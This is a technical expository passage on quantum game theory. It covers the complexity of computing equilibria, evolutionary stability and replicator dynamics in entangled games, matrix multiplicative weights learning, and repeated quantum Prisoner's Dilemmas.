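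An exact equilibrium can involve irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write out in full. Bostanci and Watrous therefore ask for an ε-approximate equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, if player 1 shows heads with probability 0.51 and player 2 mixes evenly, the profile is a 0.02-approximate equilibrium, because the most either player could gain is the 0.02 that player 2 would get by always showing tails.

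They prove that finding such a profile is PPAD-complete. PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed", is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Its defining example is the end-of-the-line problem, which involves a huge collection of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a short program gives the neighbours of any point. One known point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a path. The task is to find another point where a path starts or ends.

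Such a point must exist, because the number of points is finite and the path from the known point cannot revisit any of them. But n-bit labels allow 2ⁿ points, so following the arrows could take exponentially many steps. PPAD is the class of search problems that a fast computation can translate into this one. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in the same way. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

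Finding approximate equilibria of classical games is already PPAD-complete, and quantum games include classical ones, so the quantum problem is at least as hard. Bostanci and Watrous had to show that it also belongs to PPAD and is therefore no harder.

Their proof adapts Nash's 1951 argument, in which an adjustment improves each player's strategy and leaves only equilibria fixed. No simple formula for the adjustment is known in the quantum case, so they compute it approximately with semidefinite programming, a standard method for optimising over matrices. They then represent the players' strategies as points in a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and divide this simplex into small pieces. Finding a fixed point of an approximation that is linear on each piece was already known to be in PPAD. Finally, they bound the errors to show that this fixed point gives an equilibrium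 within ε.

The comparison with classical games depends on how one measures the size of the problem. Bostanci and Watrous assume that the input lists every entry of the payoff matrices, which grow exponentially with the number of qubits. Even with input this large, the result does not follow from turning the quantum game into an ordinary payoff table, because the table would need a row for every strategy on a fine grid, making it exponentially larger than the matrices.

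A quantum computer might find equilibria faster than a classical one. Li (2011), in *BQP and PPAD*, conjectures that it could solve every PPAD problem efficiently, and proves that this is equivalent to having an efficient quantum algorithm for a quantum version of Nash equilibrium. Li also proves that if exactly one of N candidates is a solution and the algorithm can only check whether a given candidate is correct, even a quantum computer needs a number of checks proportional to √N. For n-bit candidates, that is 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. This rules out a fast blind search, but an algorithm that used the structure of the payoffs could be faster.

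## Which equilibria survive when strategies spread through a population

In many quantum equilibria, a player can switch to another move without lowering their payoff. Two players at such an equilibrium have no reason to leave it. But in a large population, where many pairs play the same game and successful strategies spread, players who switch will eventually meet each other, and they may then earn more than players who did not switch.

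In 1973 Maynard Smith and Price introduced a stricter test than Nash equilibrium for strategies that spread through a biological population. A strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if, once the whole population plays it, a small group playing any other strategy cannot invade. The players need not reason about the game, since a strategy can be an inherited trait.

### The two conditions and the replicator equation

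Suppose a large population plays a symmetric game in random pairs, and write P(x, y) for the payoff to a player using x against an opponent using y. Everyone uses x except for a small share ε of mutants, who use y. A resident then expects (1 − ε)P(x, x) + εP(x, y), and a mutant expects (1 − ε)P(y, x) + εP(y, y). When ε is small, the terms with 1 − ε decide who does better, unless they are equal. The strategy x is therefore an ESS if, for every other strategy y, either

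- P(x, x) > P(y, x), or
- P(x, x) = P(y, x) and P(x, y) > P(y, y).

If both players using x is a strict equilibrium, x is an ESS. Every ESS gives a Nash equilibrium, but the converse is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows this with a game in which both players earn 2 if both choose the first strategy and 1 otherwise. If everyone chooses the second strategy, a single mutant who chooses the first also earns 1, so it does as well as everyone else. Once two mutants meet, they earn 2 each, and their strategy spreads.

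Some equilibria survive even though mutants earn as much against residents as residents earn against each other. In the Marinatto-Weber Prisoner's Dilemma that starts from (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2, each player earns 2.5 if exactly one of them flips their qubit and 2 otherwise. If residents flip with probability ½, they average 2.25 against each other, and any mutant also averages 2.25 against them. But mutants who always flip earn only 2 against each other, while residents average 2.25 against these mutants, so the mutants die out.

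In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Quantum Games*, Iqbal and Toor find that the symmetric mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable whenever the weight β of DD is between 1/3 and 2/3. Their proof treats the equilibrium as strict, using a payoff formula that gives 8 at β = ½, which is more than any payoff in the game. The conclusion still holds by the second condition for evolutionary stability, because residents earn (3β − 1 − p)² more against mutants who leave their qubit alone with probability p than those mutants earn against each other.

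The replicator equation describes how the shares change over time. If xᵢ is the share of players using strategy i, fᵢ their expected payoff in the current population and F the population's average payoff, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F).

With two strategies, this becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂), where x is the share of the population using the first. In the classical Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors earn 1 + x more than cooperators when a share x cooperates, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x) and the cooperators disappear. When a single population plays a game with finitely many strategies, every ESS is an attractor of the replicator equation, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance, but some attractors are not ESSs.

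### Quantum mutants in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Iqbal and Toor also ask whether mutants with quantum moves can invade a population of defectors in the EWL scheme at maximal entanglement. Mutants who only superpose C and D fail, because their moves act like weighted coins. A mutant who uses a move from the 1999 two-parameter set, with angles θ and φ, earns

5 sin²φ cos²(θ/2) + sin²(θ/2)

against D. For any move other than D itself, this exceeds the residents' payoff of 1 when φ is above about 26.6 degrees. Iqbal and Toor describe D as an ESS below that angle, but an ESS must resist every mutant, and Q earns 5 against D. Within this set, D is therefore not an ESS. Q is one, because mutual Q is a strict equilibrium there.

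When players can use any unitary move, the game has no pure equilibrium at maximal entanglement, so no pure move, including Q, is evolutionarily stable.

With less entanglement, the full set does contain an ESS. For s between 0 and 1/3, the superposition (D + iσy)/√2 earns 1 + 2s against itself and is the only best reply to itself, so no other unitary move or mixture of such moves can invade. Mixing D and iσy with equal probability is also an equilibrium, although mutants who use the superposition can invade it. They earn 1 + s against the residents, as the residents do, but 1 + 2s against each other.

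The tied equilibria in the class B extension have the same weakness. When cooperators enter a population where everyone uses a new move, they earn the same 2.25 against that move as everyone else, but they earn 3 when they meet each other.

### The same equilibrium with and without stability

In the Marinatto-Weber scheme, a change in the starting state can make an equilibrium unstable without removing it. Iqbal and Toor, in *Entanglement and Dynamic Stability of Nash Equilibria in a Symmetric Quantum Game*, analyse a family of games that includes this one:

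| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: second** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

The second strategy earns more whatever the opponent does, so it is an ESS. Now let the qubits start in a|11⟩ + b|22⟩, where 1 and 2 stand for the two strategies. At |a|² = 1 the game is the classical one, and players choose the second strategy by flipping. At |a|² = ¼ the effective payoffs are:

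| | Player 2 leaves | Player 2 flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| **Player 1 flips** | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Both players flipping their qubits is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to leaving their qubit alone while the other flips still earns 1.5. But against someone who leaves their qubit alone, a player earns 2.5 by doing the same and only 0.5 by flipping. Any group of mutants who leave their qubits alone will therefore take over, however small the group.

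The mutants take over slowly at first because their advantage depends on meeting each other. If x is their share of the population, the replicator equation is dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x). Starting from 1 percent, the mutants need about 51 units of time to reach half the population, but less than 3 more to reach 99 percent.

Flipping's loss of stability at |a|² = ¼ matters even though no referee could prepare exactly that weight, because a population that flips becomes gradually easier to invade as |a|² approaches ¼ from above. For |a|² between ¼ and ¾, leaving and flipping are both ESSs, and mutants who leave can take over a population that flips only if their share exceeds (4|a|² − 1)/2. This threshold is 50 percent at |a|² = ½, 10 percent at 0.3 and 2 percent at 0.26. Below ¼, flipping is no longer an equilibrium.

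The threshold share is also the game's mixed equilibrium, which is never stable here. Iqbal and Toor's *Darwinism in quantum systems?* shows that in symmetric two-player games with starting states a|11⟩ + b|22⟩, changing a and b can affect the stability of pure equilibria but not of mixed ones. A mixed equilibrium is an ESS exactly when S(g − h) is negative, where S = w₁ + w₄ − w₂ − w₃. The quantity S(g − h) measures how much a player's preference depends on the opponent's move. For all these starting states, S equals 1.

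Other starting states can change the sign of S. If the Prisoner's Dilemma starts from (|CD⟩ + |DC⟩)/√2, S is −1, and each player earns 2.5 when both leave or both flip, and 2 otherwise. Mixing evenly is an equilibrium in which each player earns 2.25, as it was from (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2, but now mutants who always leave earn 2.5 from each other and invade.

Iqbal and Toor show that states of the simpler form can also change the stability of a mixed equilibrium in three-player games. *Quantum mechanics gives stability to a Nash equilibrium* reports that, in a modified version of two-player rock-paper-scissors, a suitable entangled starting state turns the mixed equilibrium into an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

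The Marinatto-Weber results do not support the claim in the review *Evolutionary stability in quantum games* (2007) that quantum mechanics has a role in evolution "higher than just keeping the atoms together". A classical draw with the same weights produces the same payoffs and therefore the same evolution. In their revised paper on replicator dynamics, Iqbal and Toor add that a physical application would need a mechanism to link payoffs to reproduction and another to prepare the shared state again for every game.

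### Two populations

In an asymmetric game, such as one between males and females, the players in each role come from a separate population. Mutants in one population never play each other, so such games cannot decide between a mutant strategy and an established one that earn the same payoff. The second ESS condition therefore has no counterpart, and a pair of strategies is evolutionarily stable only if it is a strict equilibrium.

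The replicator equations lead to the same result. Let x be the share of the first population that leaves and y the share of the second. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (player 1's gain from leaving instead of flipping, given y),

and the equation for y has the same form. Suppose nearly everyone in both populations plays some pure profile, and a small share u of the first population deviates. If the residents' strategy earns m more than the deviation, then du/dt is approximately −mu. The growth rate of a deviation is therefore the negative of the residents' payoff advantage.

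If m is positive in both populations, small deviations die out and the profile is an attractor. If m is negative in either population, deviations grow there. If m is zero in one population, that population can stay at any mixture of the two strategies while the other keeps playing its strategy in the profile, so it does not return to the profile after a deviation. Iqbal and Toor conclude that, for every Marinatto-Weber starting state, the pure profiles that are attractors are exactly the strict equilibria. This is a general property of such asymmetric games, and *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* also uses it.

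Their main example is the game whose strict equilibrium moves when the starting weights are a fraction t = 50/61 of the way along a line from (1, 0, 0, 0). Its classical table, which they specify by the four off-diagonal payoffs (2, −1, −1, 3), is:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first** | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Player 1: second** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The growth rates of deviations by player 1 and player 2, in that order, are:

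| Profile | At t = 0 | At t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave | −1, −1 | −0.66, 0.22 |
| Player 1 leaves, player 2 flips | −2, 1 | −0.72, −0.22 |

At the start, both populations settle on leaving. By the end, flipping spreads through the second population instead. At t = 50/61, player 2's rates at the two profiles are both zero, and stability passes from one profile to the other. At this value of t, if everyone in the first population plays leaving, the second can remain at any mixture.

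Just past the threshold, the new equilibrium attracts only weakly. At t = 0.85, a small deviation in the second population takes about 62 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its size, compared with about 10 at t = 1.

Changing the starting state can also turn a tied equilibrium into a strict one. *Studies in the Theory of Quantum Games* (Iqbal, 2004) gives an example in which the players earn 2 and 1 respectively if both choose the first strategy, and 1 and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second strategy is a classical equilibrium, but neither player loses by switching alone. If the referee gives |22⟩ any positive weight β in the starting state, two players who flip reach the best cell with probability β. A player who instead leaves the state unchanged while the other flips loses that chance, which is worth β on average. Both flipping is therefore a strict equilibrium, although the loss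 from switching is only 0.01 when β = 0.01.

### Why a mixed equilibrium never attracts two populations

At a mixed equilibrium, each population is indifferent between its two strategies because of the mixture in the other population. A small change in the first population's mixture does not affect that population's own preferences. It affects those of the second population. If u and v are small departures from the equilibrium shares x* and y*, then

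du/dt = k₁v and dv/dt = k₂u,

where k₁ = x*(1 − x*)S(g₁ − h₁) and k₂ = y*(1 − y*)S(g₂ − h₂). Neither equation contains a term that pulls a population back towards its own equilibrium share.

If k₁ and k₂ have the same sign, the equilibrium is a saddle. Some combinations of u and v shrink, but others grow at the rate √(k₁k₂), and almost any disturbance includes a growing one. If the signs differ, the equilibrium is a centre, and the populations circle it without getting closer. The equations for u and v are only approximations, so they could miss a slow spiral inwards. Iqbal and Toor rule this out by finding a quantity that stays constant along every path, so the paths are closed loops.

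In matching pennies, x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant as the populations change. Small cycles around the even mixture have period 2π/|S|. The populations therefore cycle half as fast as in the classical game when the starting state has S = ½, and they stop moving when S = 0.

The product k₁k₂ contains S², which is never negative, so changing the starting state cannot turn a saddle into a centre or the reverse. But it can remove the mixed equilibrium. In the matching pennies game with uneven payoffs, the classical populations circle this equilibrium. With the starting weights that give the game a strict pure equilibrium, the formula puts the mixed equilibrium at x = 11/8, but a share cannot exceed 1. The populations therefore stop cycling and settle on the strict equilibrium.

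In the Prisoner's Dilemma played from (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2, the stability of an even mixture of leaving the qubit alone and flipping it depends on whether there are one or two populations. In a single population, the mixture is an ESS, and small departures from it shrink at the rate ¼. With two populations, departures that are the same in both still shrink at that rate, but any difference between the populations grows at the rate ¼. One population ends up always leaving its qubit alone and the other always flipping, which raises everyone's payoff from 2.25 to 2.5.

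### Entanglement and a coordination game

The coordination game that Iqbal and Abbott study in the EWL scheme can have an equilibrium that is stable only because of entanglement. If both players earn 1 when their measured results agree and 0 otherwise, each player's expected payoff is the probability of agreement. In the classical game, choosing each strategy with probability ½ is an equilibrium but not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Mutants who always choose the first strategy agree with residents half the time, as often as residents agree with each other, but they always agree among themselves.

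The quantum counterpart is the single move (C + √2 D − Q)/2. Two players who both use it agree with probability (1 + sin γ)/2. The minus sign comes from rewriting Iqbal and Abbott's two-parameter set with iσx as the flip. With any entanglement, every other move in the set agrees with this move less often, so the equilibrium is strict and the move is an ESS. It resists any group of mutants that makes up less than (sin γ)/2 of the population, even if the mutants use several different moves. This guaranteed limit is 10 percent at s = 0.04 and 50 percent at maximal entanglement.

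When players can use any unitary move, it remains an equilibrium but is not an ESS, because other moves give exactly the same payoffs. The simplest example is C and Q. Q acts like C, except that the referee may reverse both players' results. Results that agree still agree after both are reversed, so in this game C and Q earn the same payoff against every opponent and leave every opponent with the same payoff.

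More generally, a player can follow any move with cos ψ C + sin ψ Q, for any angle ψ, without changing how often the results agree. Every move therefore has a continuum of duplicates. Mutants who use a duplicate earn the same as residents against every opponent, including other mutants, so neither ESS condition can hold. Iqbal and Abbott conclude that the full game has no ESS at any entanglement level, even if the players randomise. Even C, a strict equilibrium strategy of the classical game, is not an ESS here, because Q duplicates it.

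Unlike the mutants that take over at |a|² = ¼, these mutants gain no advantage by meeting each other, so selection leaves their share of the population unchanged.

### Counting duplicates as one strategy

The equilibrium becomes stable again if all moves with identical payoffs count as one strategy. With entanglement, each merged strategy corresponds to a point on a sphere. If the angle between a strategy's point and the equilibrium's point is δ, the two strategies agree with probability (1 + sin γ cos δ)/2. When γ is above zero, this probability is largest only at δ = 0, so the merged equilibrium is strict and is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

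Iqbal and Abbott explain what each way of counting assumes:

- **Duplicates merged.** Only the payoffs of this game affect how strategies spread. The replicator equation then determines the total share of each family of duplicates, and the proportions within a family stay fixed.
- **Duplicates kept separate.** The moves differ in a way that matters outside the payoff table. One may cost more to carry out or suffer more from noise, or the players may also use it in another game.
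- **Only the two-parameter set.** Some physical constraint rules out the other moves. The set happens to contain no duplicate of the equilibrium move, but the constraint needs its own justification, as Benjamin and Hayden argued about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Merging duplicate moves is the natural choice when the question is what selection favours in this game alone. Any disadvantage of using one duplicate rather than another would belong in the payoffs, and the moves would then no longer be duplicates. If duplicates are kept separate, a weaker form of stability remains, because the family as a whole resists every mutant from outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same idea for classical games, where a population can drift among equivalent strategies and still drive out all others.

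Even after merging, the quantum equilibrium's stability is limited. When sin γ = ½, residents at the equilibrium agree with probability 0.75. In a population whose strategy lies 10 degrees away on the sphere, towards C, players agree with each other with probability about 0.758. A few players who use the equilibrium strategy agree with its members only about 0.746 of the time, so they cannot bring the population back to the equilibrium. Everyone playing C is also an ESS after merging, and it gives a higher payoff because the results always agree, except at maximal entanglement, where the quantum equilibrium matches it.

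Small changes to the payoffs can also destroy the equilibrium itself. Iqbal and Abbott give each player a small bonus η, below ½, whenever the opponent's result is D. In the classical game, a player cannot influence the opponent's result, so the bonus changes no best reply and the even mixture is still an equilibrium. With entanglement, a player's move also affects the opponent's result, and moves that used to be duplicates now earn different amounts. At γ = 45 degrees, a player at the old equilibrium receives the bonus with probability 0.802. With one of the former duplicates, the two players' results agree just as often, but the player receives the bonus with probability 0.806, so switching to it raises the player's payoff.

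The gain is about 0.0044η, so with a bonus of η = 0.1, a small group of these deviants would take roughly 1,600 units of time to double its share. No other deviation can gain more than about 0.2η, because none agrees more often with the old equilibrium move and players already receive the bonus 80 percent of the time. The old move therefore remains an approximate equilibrium when the bonus is small. Iqbal and Abbott also leave open whether the altered game has an exact equilibrium nearby.

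## What happens when the two players adjust from round to round

Two players who meet repeatedly may adjust to earlier rounds without planning ahead, in which case the main question is whether they ever reach an equilibrium of the single game. Or they may treat the whole series as one long game, in which a sacrifice now can bring a gain later. This longer game has its own equilibria, including some with cooperation that no single round would support.

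### Players who prepare states

Research on learning mostly uses a different kind of quantum game from the EWL scheme. Each player prepares a quantum state and sends it to a referee, who measures the two systems together and assigns payoffs based on the result. The players receive no entangled pair, but the game can still be quantum because separate measurements of the two systems may be unable to reproduce the referee's joint measurement. If the referee only reads each qubit as 0 or 1, the game is a classical game with mixed strategies.

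Players may also randomise over states. A density matrix contains everything about such a mixture that can affect a measurement. For one qubit, the density matrices correspond to the points of a ball of radius 1. Pure states lie on the surface, with |0⟩ at the north pole and |1⟩ at the south pole. Points inside the ball are mixtures, and the centre is the even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩. Because the ball is convex and expected payoffs are linear in each player's matrix, a fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

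### Following the leader, with a penalty

Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and Bambos (2023), in *Learning in Quantum Games*, study a family of learning rules called "follow the quantum regularized leader". At each moment, a player chooses the density matrix X that maximises

(total payoff X would have earned against the opponent's play so far) − h(X),

where h is a fixed penalty. Without the penalty, players would jump to whichever state had the best record. With it, they move gradually as the evidence accumulates.

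The best-known rule in the family, matrix multiplicative weights, uses an entropy penalty that pulls the player's state toward the centre of the ball. For a qubit, the player's accumulated payoffs form a vector y, called the score. The state lies in the direction of y at distance tanh|y| from the centre, so it gets closer to the surface as y gets longer. In a classical game, this rule reduces to the replicator equation.

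A qubit state's distance from the centre of the Bloch ball determines the eigenvalues of its density matrix, which evolve like the probabilities in classical learning. Its direction from the centre determines the eigenvectors, whose motion has no classical counterpart.

A player's regret after time T is the total payoff of the best fixed state in hindsight, minus the payoff the player actually received. If the player uses the entropy penalty and starts at the centre, regret never exceeds log d, where d is the number of distinguishable states of the player's system. For a qubit this bound is about 0.69, so regret per unit of time is at most about 0.69/T.

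Players can have low regret and still choose bad strategies. Lotidis and colleagues cite a classical result of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which players with no regret use only strictly dominated strategies on average.

### Which equilibria attract learners

If play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Otherwise, one player could earn more with another state. That state's lead in accumulated payoff would grow without limit while the penalty stayed bounded, so the player would eventually move towards it. A profile must also be an equilibrium if it is stable, meaning that play starting nearby stays close to it.

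Lotidis and colleagues prove that only pure equilibria can be both stable and attracting. Payoffs are linear in a player's own state, so that state does not affect the direction in which the player's score changes. A set of possible scores therefore keeps its volume as it moves. An equilibrium inside the ball cannot attract all nearby play, because the set would have to shrink to a point. Near a pure equilibrium, the scores can grow without limit while the corresponding states bunch together at the ball's surface. Partly mixed states of larger systems need a longer argument.

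A player who starts at a pure state stays there, because zero eigenvalues remain zero. Every pure state has other pure states arbitrarily close to it, so none can attract all its neighbours. The definition of "attracting" therefore considers only starting mixtures that contain the target state. For a qubit, these include every point inside the Bloch ball.

A condition called variational stability guarantees that an equilibrium X* attracts play. It requires that, for every other profile X near X*,

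Σᵢ tr[Vᵢ(X)(Xᵢ − Xᵢ*)] < 0,

where Vᵢ(X) is the matrix of player i's payoffs against the opponent's current state. In other words, if each player compares their current state with their equilibrium state, holding the opponent's state fixed, the gains from returning add up to a positive number.

In classical games, every strict equilibrium attracts learners of this kind, but a strict quantum equilibrium may not. Let n and e be the north and east coordinates of a player's point, and suppose that player 1's payoff is n₁ + 2e₁e₂ and player 2's is n₂ + 2e₁e₂. The players are at a strict equilibrium when both choose the north pole, and each gets a payoff of 1. If both points tilt slightly east by the same amount e, the sum in the variational stability condition is about 3e², which is positive, so the condition fails. Under matrix multiplicative weights, the tilt grows roughly in proportion to time,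 and play moves to another equilibrium at n = 0.5 and e ≈ 0.87, where each player gets 2. If the factor 2 in the payoffs is replaced by ¼, the north pole is variationally stable and attracts nearby play.

Small changes in the payoffs can also move a strict quantum equilibrium. If player 1 receives a small bonus proportional to e₁, player 1's best reply shifts slightly east of the pole. In a finite classical game, by contrast, a strict equilibrium does not move if the change is small enough.

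### Circling in zero-sum games

Lotidis and colleagues show that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both density matrices have full rank, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. For qubits, full rank means that both points lie strictly inside the Bloch ball. The dynamics preserve volume and conserve a quantity that keeps each path within a bounded region, provided that scores giving the same states are treated as one. Poincaré's recurrence theorem therefore applies.

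A version of matching pennies shows the motion explicitly. Player 1 earns the dot product r₁·r₂ of the players' points, and player 2 loses the same amount. In equilibrium both players choose the centre. Under matrix multiplicative weights, the scores follow

dy₁/dt = r₂ and dy₂/dt = −r₁.

If the points start 0.8 from the centre in perpendicular directions, they rotate at that distance and return to their starting positions every 8.6 units of time. Neither state becomes more or less mixed. Each player could always gain 0.8 by switching to the best reply, so actual play never approaches equilibrium.

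Each player's average position approaches the centre. Player 2's average position up to time T is (y₁(T) − y₁(0))/T. Because the score y₁ always has length 1.10, this average lies within 2.2/T of the centre, and the same bound holds for player 1. After 220 units of time, neither player could gain more than 0.01 by deviating from the pair of average states.

In every zero-sum game, the average profile approaches Nash equilibrium if both players' average regrets tend to zero. Because payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, the two average regrets add up to the duality gap, which is the total the players could gain by deviating separately from the average profile. The gap therefore tends to zero when both average regrets do. Lin, Piliouras and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Learning and Equilibrium Computation in Quantum Games*, establish the result for any learning method whose average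 regret vanishes.

In other games, the guarantee is weaker: the average of the joint states approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed state instead of following the joint plan. The states that learners reach this way are separable, so shared classical randomness could produce them. Lin and colleagues construct entangled coarse correlated equilibria that this kind of learning cannot reach.

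A player following a joint plan might also profit by applying a physical operation to the state they receive. Sarkar (2026), in *Coherent Swap Regret and Channel-Proof Learning*, measures regret against all such operations and gives a learning method that limits it. After a number of rounds proportional to d log d/ε², where d is the size of the larger of the two players' systems, the average play is within ε of a separable correlated equilibrium, so neither player can gain more than ε by applying an operation to their own state.

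### When players see only their payoffs

The rules above require players to know the payoff they would have received from every state. *Payoff-Based Learning with Matrix Multiplicative Weights in Quantum Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapts matrix multiplicative weights to players who see only their own payoffs.

A player with finitely many classical strategies can estimate the payoff of each one by dividing an observed payoff by the probability of playing the strategy that earned it. This fails for a continuum of quantum states, so players instead make small random changes to their state and use the resulting payoffs to estimate which direction of change would increase their payoff.

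In zero-sum games, the rate depends on what the players observe:

| What each player observes | Error of average play after T rounds |
|---|---|
| What every state would have earned | order 1/√T |
| The expected payoff of the states played | order 1/√T |
| The payoff from one random measurement | order 1/T^(1/4) |

Jain and Watrous had proved the first rate. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about ten thousand rounds at the first two rates and a hundred million at the third. In general games, a modified version of the method converges with high probability to variationally stable equilibria if play starts close enough to one.

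The paper's definition of the duality gap compares each player's state with a fixed equilibrium state instead of a best reply. In matching pennies, an even mix of heads and tails earns zero on average against any strategy, so this gap is zero for every profile, contrary to the paper's claim that it is zero only at equilibrium. In such games, a small gap of this kind does not show that play is close to equilibrium.

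### Getting actual play to converge

Optimistic learning rules use the latest payoff information to forecast the next round, which can turn circling into an inward spiral. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2025) proves that if a zero-sum game has a full-rank equilibrium, an optimistic gradient method makes actual play converge geometrically, with an error of at most Cλᵗ after t rounds for some λ below 1 that depends on the game.

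They also conjectured that optimistic matrix multiplicative weights would converge geometrically whenever the equilibrium is unique. *Average-and Last-Iterate Lower Bounds for Optimistic Matrix Mirror-Prox* (Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) disproves this by constructing a one-qubit game with a unique pure equilibrium in which the distance to equilibrium shrinks only like 1/t. With step size 1/8, the distance is about 5.3/t, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as many rounds.

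The delay comes from the eigenvectors of Alice's state, which becomes nearly pure exponentially fast but turns slowly towards the correct pure state. Her opponent, Bob, reaches his equilibrium state exponentially fast, but his early deviations leave a permanent sideways component in her score. The component in the correct direction grows in proportion to t, so her state keeps a tilt of order 1/t.

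In another of their games, averaging over T rounds leaves a duality gap of at least 1/T if the average includes the starting state, even if every later round is exactly at equilibrium.

These methods assume that players can compute with descriptions of states or payoffs. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) instead considers players who each receive a physical copy of the opponent's state and update their own state by a physical operation. In the paper's game, Bob has a dominant pure state, and Alice's best reply is its mirror image, with one coordinate of the Bloch ball reversed. No physical device can produce the mirror image of every unknown state.

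Four possible target states for Bob are enough to prevent Alice from converging to an equilibrium if she has no memory, because any fixed operation that preserves all four equilibria leaves her state unchanged. With two classical bits of memory, she can converge by storing a guess about which target Bob is using, testing it on each new copy and preparing the corresponding reply. If Bob's target can be any pure qubit state, no finite memory guarantees exact convergence. Whether finite memory could guarantee approximate convergence remains open.

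### Planning over a long game

In an infinitely repeated game, payoffs usually count for less the later they arrive. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. It can also represent the probability that another round takes place.

*Infinitely Repeated Quantum Games and Strategic Efficiency* (Ikeda and Aoki, 2020) applies this to the EWL Prisoner's Dilemma. Its formal definition carries the qubits' state from one round into the next, but its payoff calculations treat every round as a new game starting from |CC⟩. The results below assume that each round starts this way.

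In their first strategy, both players cooperate until someone deviates. After that, each chooses D or iσy with equal probability forever. This punishment is an equilibrium of the single game for s up to 2/3, so the threat is credible, and it pays each player 1 + s per round. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 in the first round and 1 + s in every later one, or 5 + δ(1 + s)/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

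δ ≥ 2/(4 − s).

The threshold is 0.5 without entanglement and rises to 0.6 at s = 2/3. Entanglement makes cooperation harder to sustain because it makes the punishment milder.

Above s = 2/3, the punishment is no longer an equilibrium of the single game. Ikeda and Aoki propose a second strategy, in which players who happen to choose D and iσy during the punishment keep that pair from then on. This strategy requires the players to see each other's moves, but the measurement reports only C or D for each qubit. Their proof also assumes R > (T + P)/2, which the usual payoffs don't satisfy because they make the two sides equal. Working through their inequalities with those payoffs gives a threshold of (6s − 2)/(5s − 1). This is 0.97 at s = 0.9 and reaches 1 at maximal entanglement, where the strategy fails.

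At maximal entanglement, a simpler threat can still sustain cooperation. The players punish deviation with the even mix of all four basic moves, which gives each of them 2.25 per round. Cooperation then requires only a discount factor δ ≥ 2/(5 − 2.25), or about 0.73.

### What a long game can sustain

By the classical folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than their minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold them. Ikeda and Aoki prove a quantum version for players who may randomise over the four basic moves. The minimax value rises from 1 in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma to 2.25, the average of the four payoffs, at maximal entanglement, so players can sustain fewer outcomes.

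If the players cannot randomise, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium with the usual payoffs only when s is below 3/5. With more entanglement, a player can answer any pure move with one that earns more than 3.

They also state an "anti-folk theorem" that mutual cooperation is impossible at maximal entanglement unless R ≥ (T + S)/2. Entanglement can make cooperation impossible, but this condition is stricter than necessary. Patient players can sustain cooperation whenever R exceeds the average of the four payoffs, which means 3R > S + T + P. With R = 2.2, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the average is 2.05, and cooperation is an equilibrium for δ above about 0.95, even though R is below (T + S)/2 = 2.5. If T rises to 10, the average becomes 3.3 and cooperation is impossible, because a player can secure 3.3 per round by mixing evenly.

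Finite repetition can add equilibria to the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma at maximal entanglement, although Ikeda and Aoki set it aside on the grounds that it adds none. Their reason holds for the classical game. In the quantum game, players can reward cooperation by later playing the equilibrium that gives each of them 2.5 instead of the one that gives each 2.25. In a game of 20 rounds without discounting, they can cooperate for 12 rounds and then play the 2.5 equilibrium for the last 8, switching to the 2.25 equilibrium for the rest of the game if anyone defects. A player who defects in round 12 gains 2 and then loses 8 × 0.25 = 2, which leaves no net gain. A player who defects earlier loses more than they gain.

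### When the qubits carry over

In *Repeated quantum game as a stochastic game*, Mukhopadhyay, Sur and colleagues (2023) do not reset the qubits between rounds. The game is therefore stochastic, meaning that its payoff table can change from round to round in response to play. The table depends on whether the round starts from CC, CD, DC or DD, and the Marinatto-Weber scheme averages these same four tables.

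They compare tit-for-tat, which starts with C and then copies the opponent's previous move, with a strategy that plays D in every round. "Equilibrium" here means only that neither player gains by switching to the other strategy. In the ordinary repeated game with the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat is a strict equilibrium when δ is above ½, and permanent defection is one for every δ. Without resetting, tit-for-tat is a strict equilibrium only when δ is above 2/3, and permanent defection only when δ is below ½. When δ is between ½ and 2/3, neither strategy is an equilibrium.

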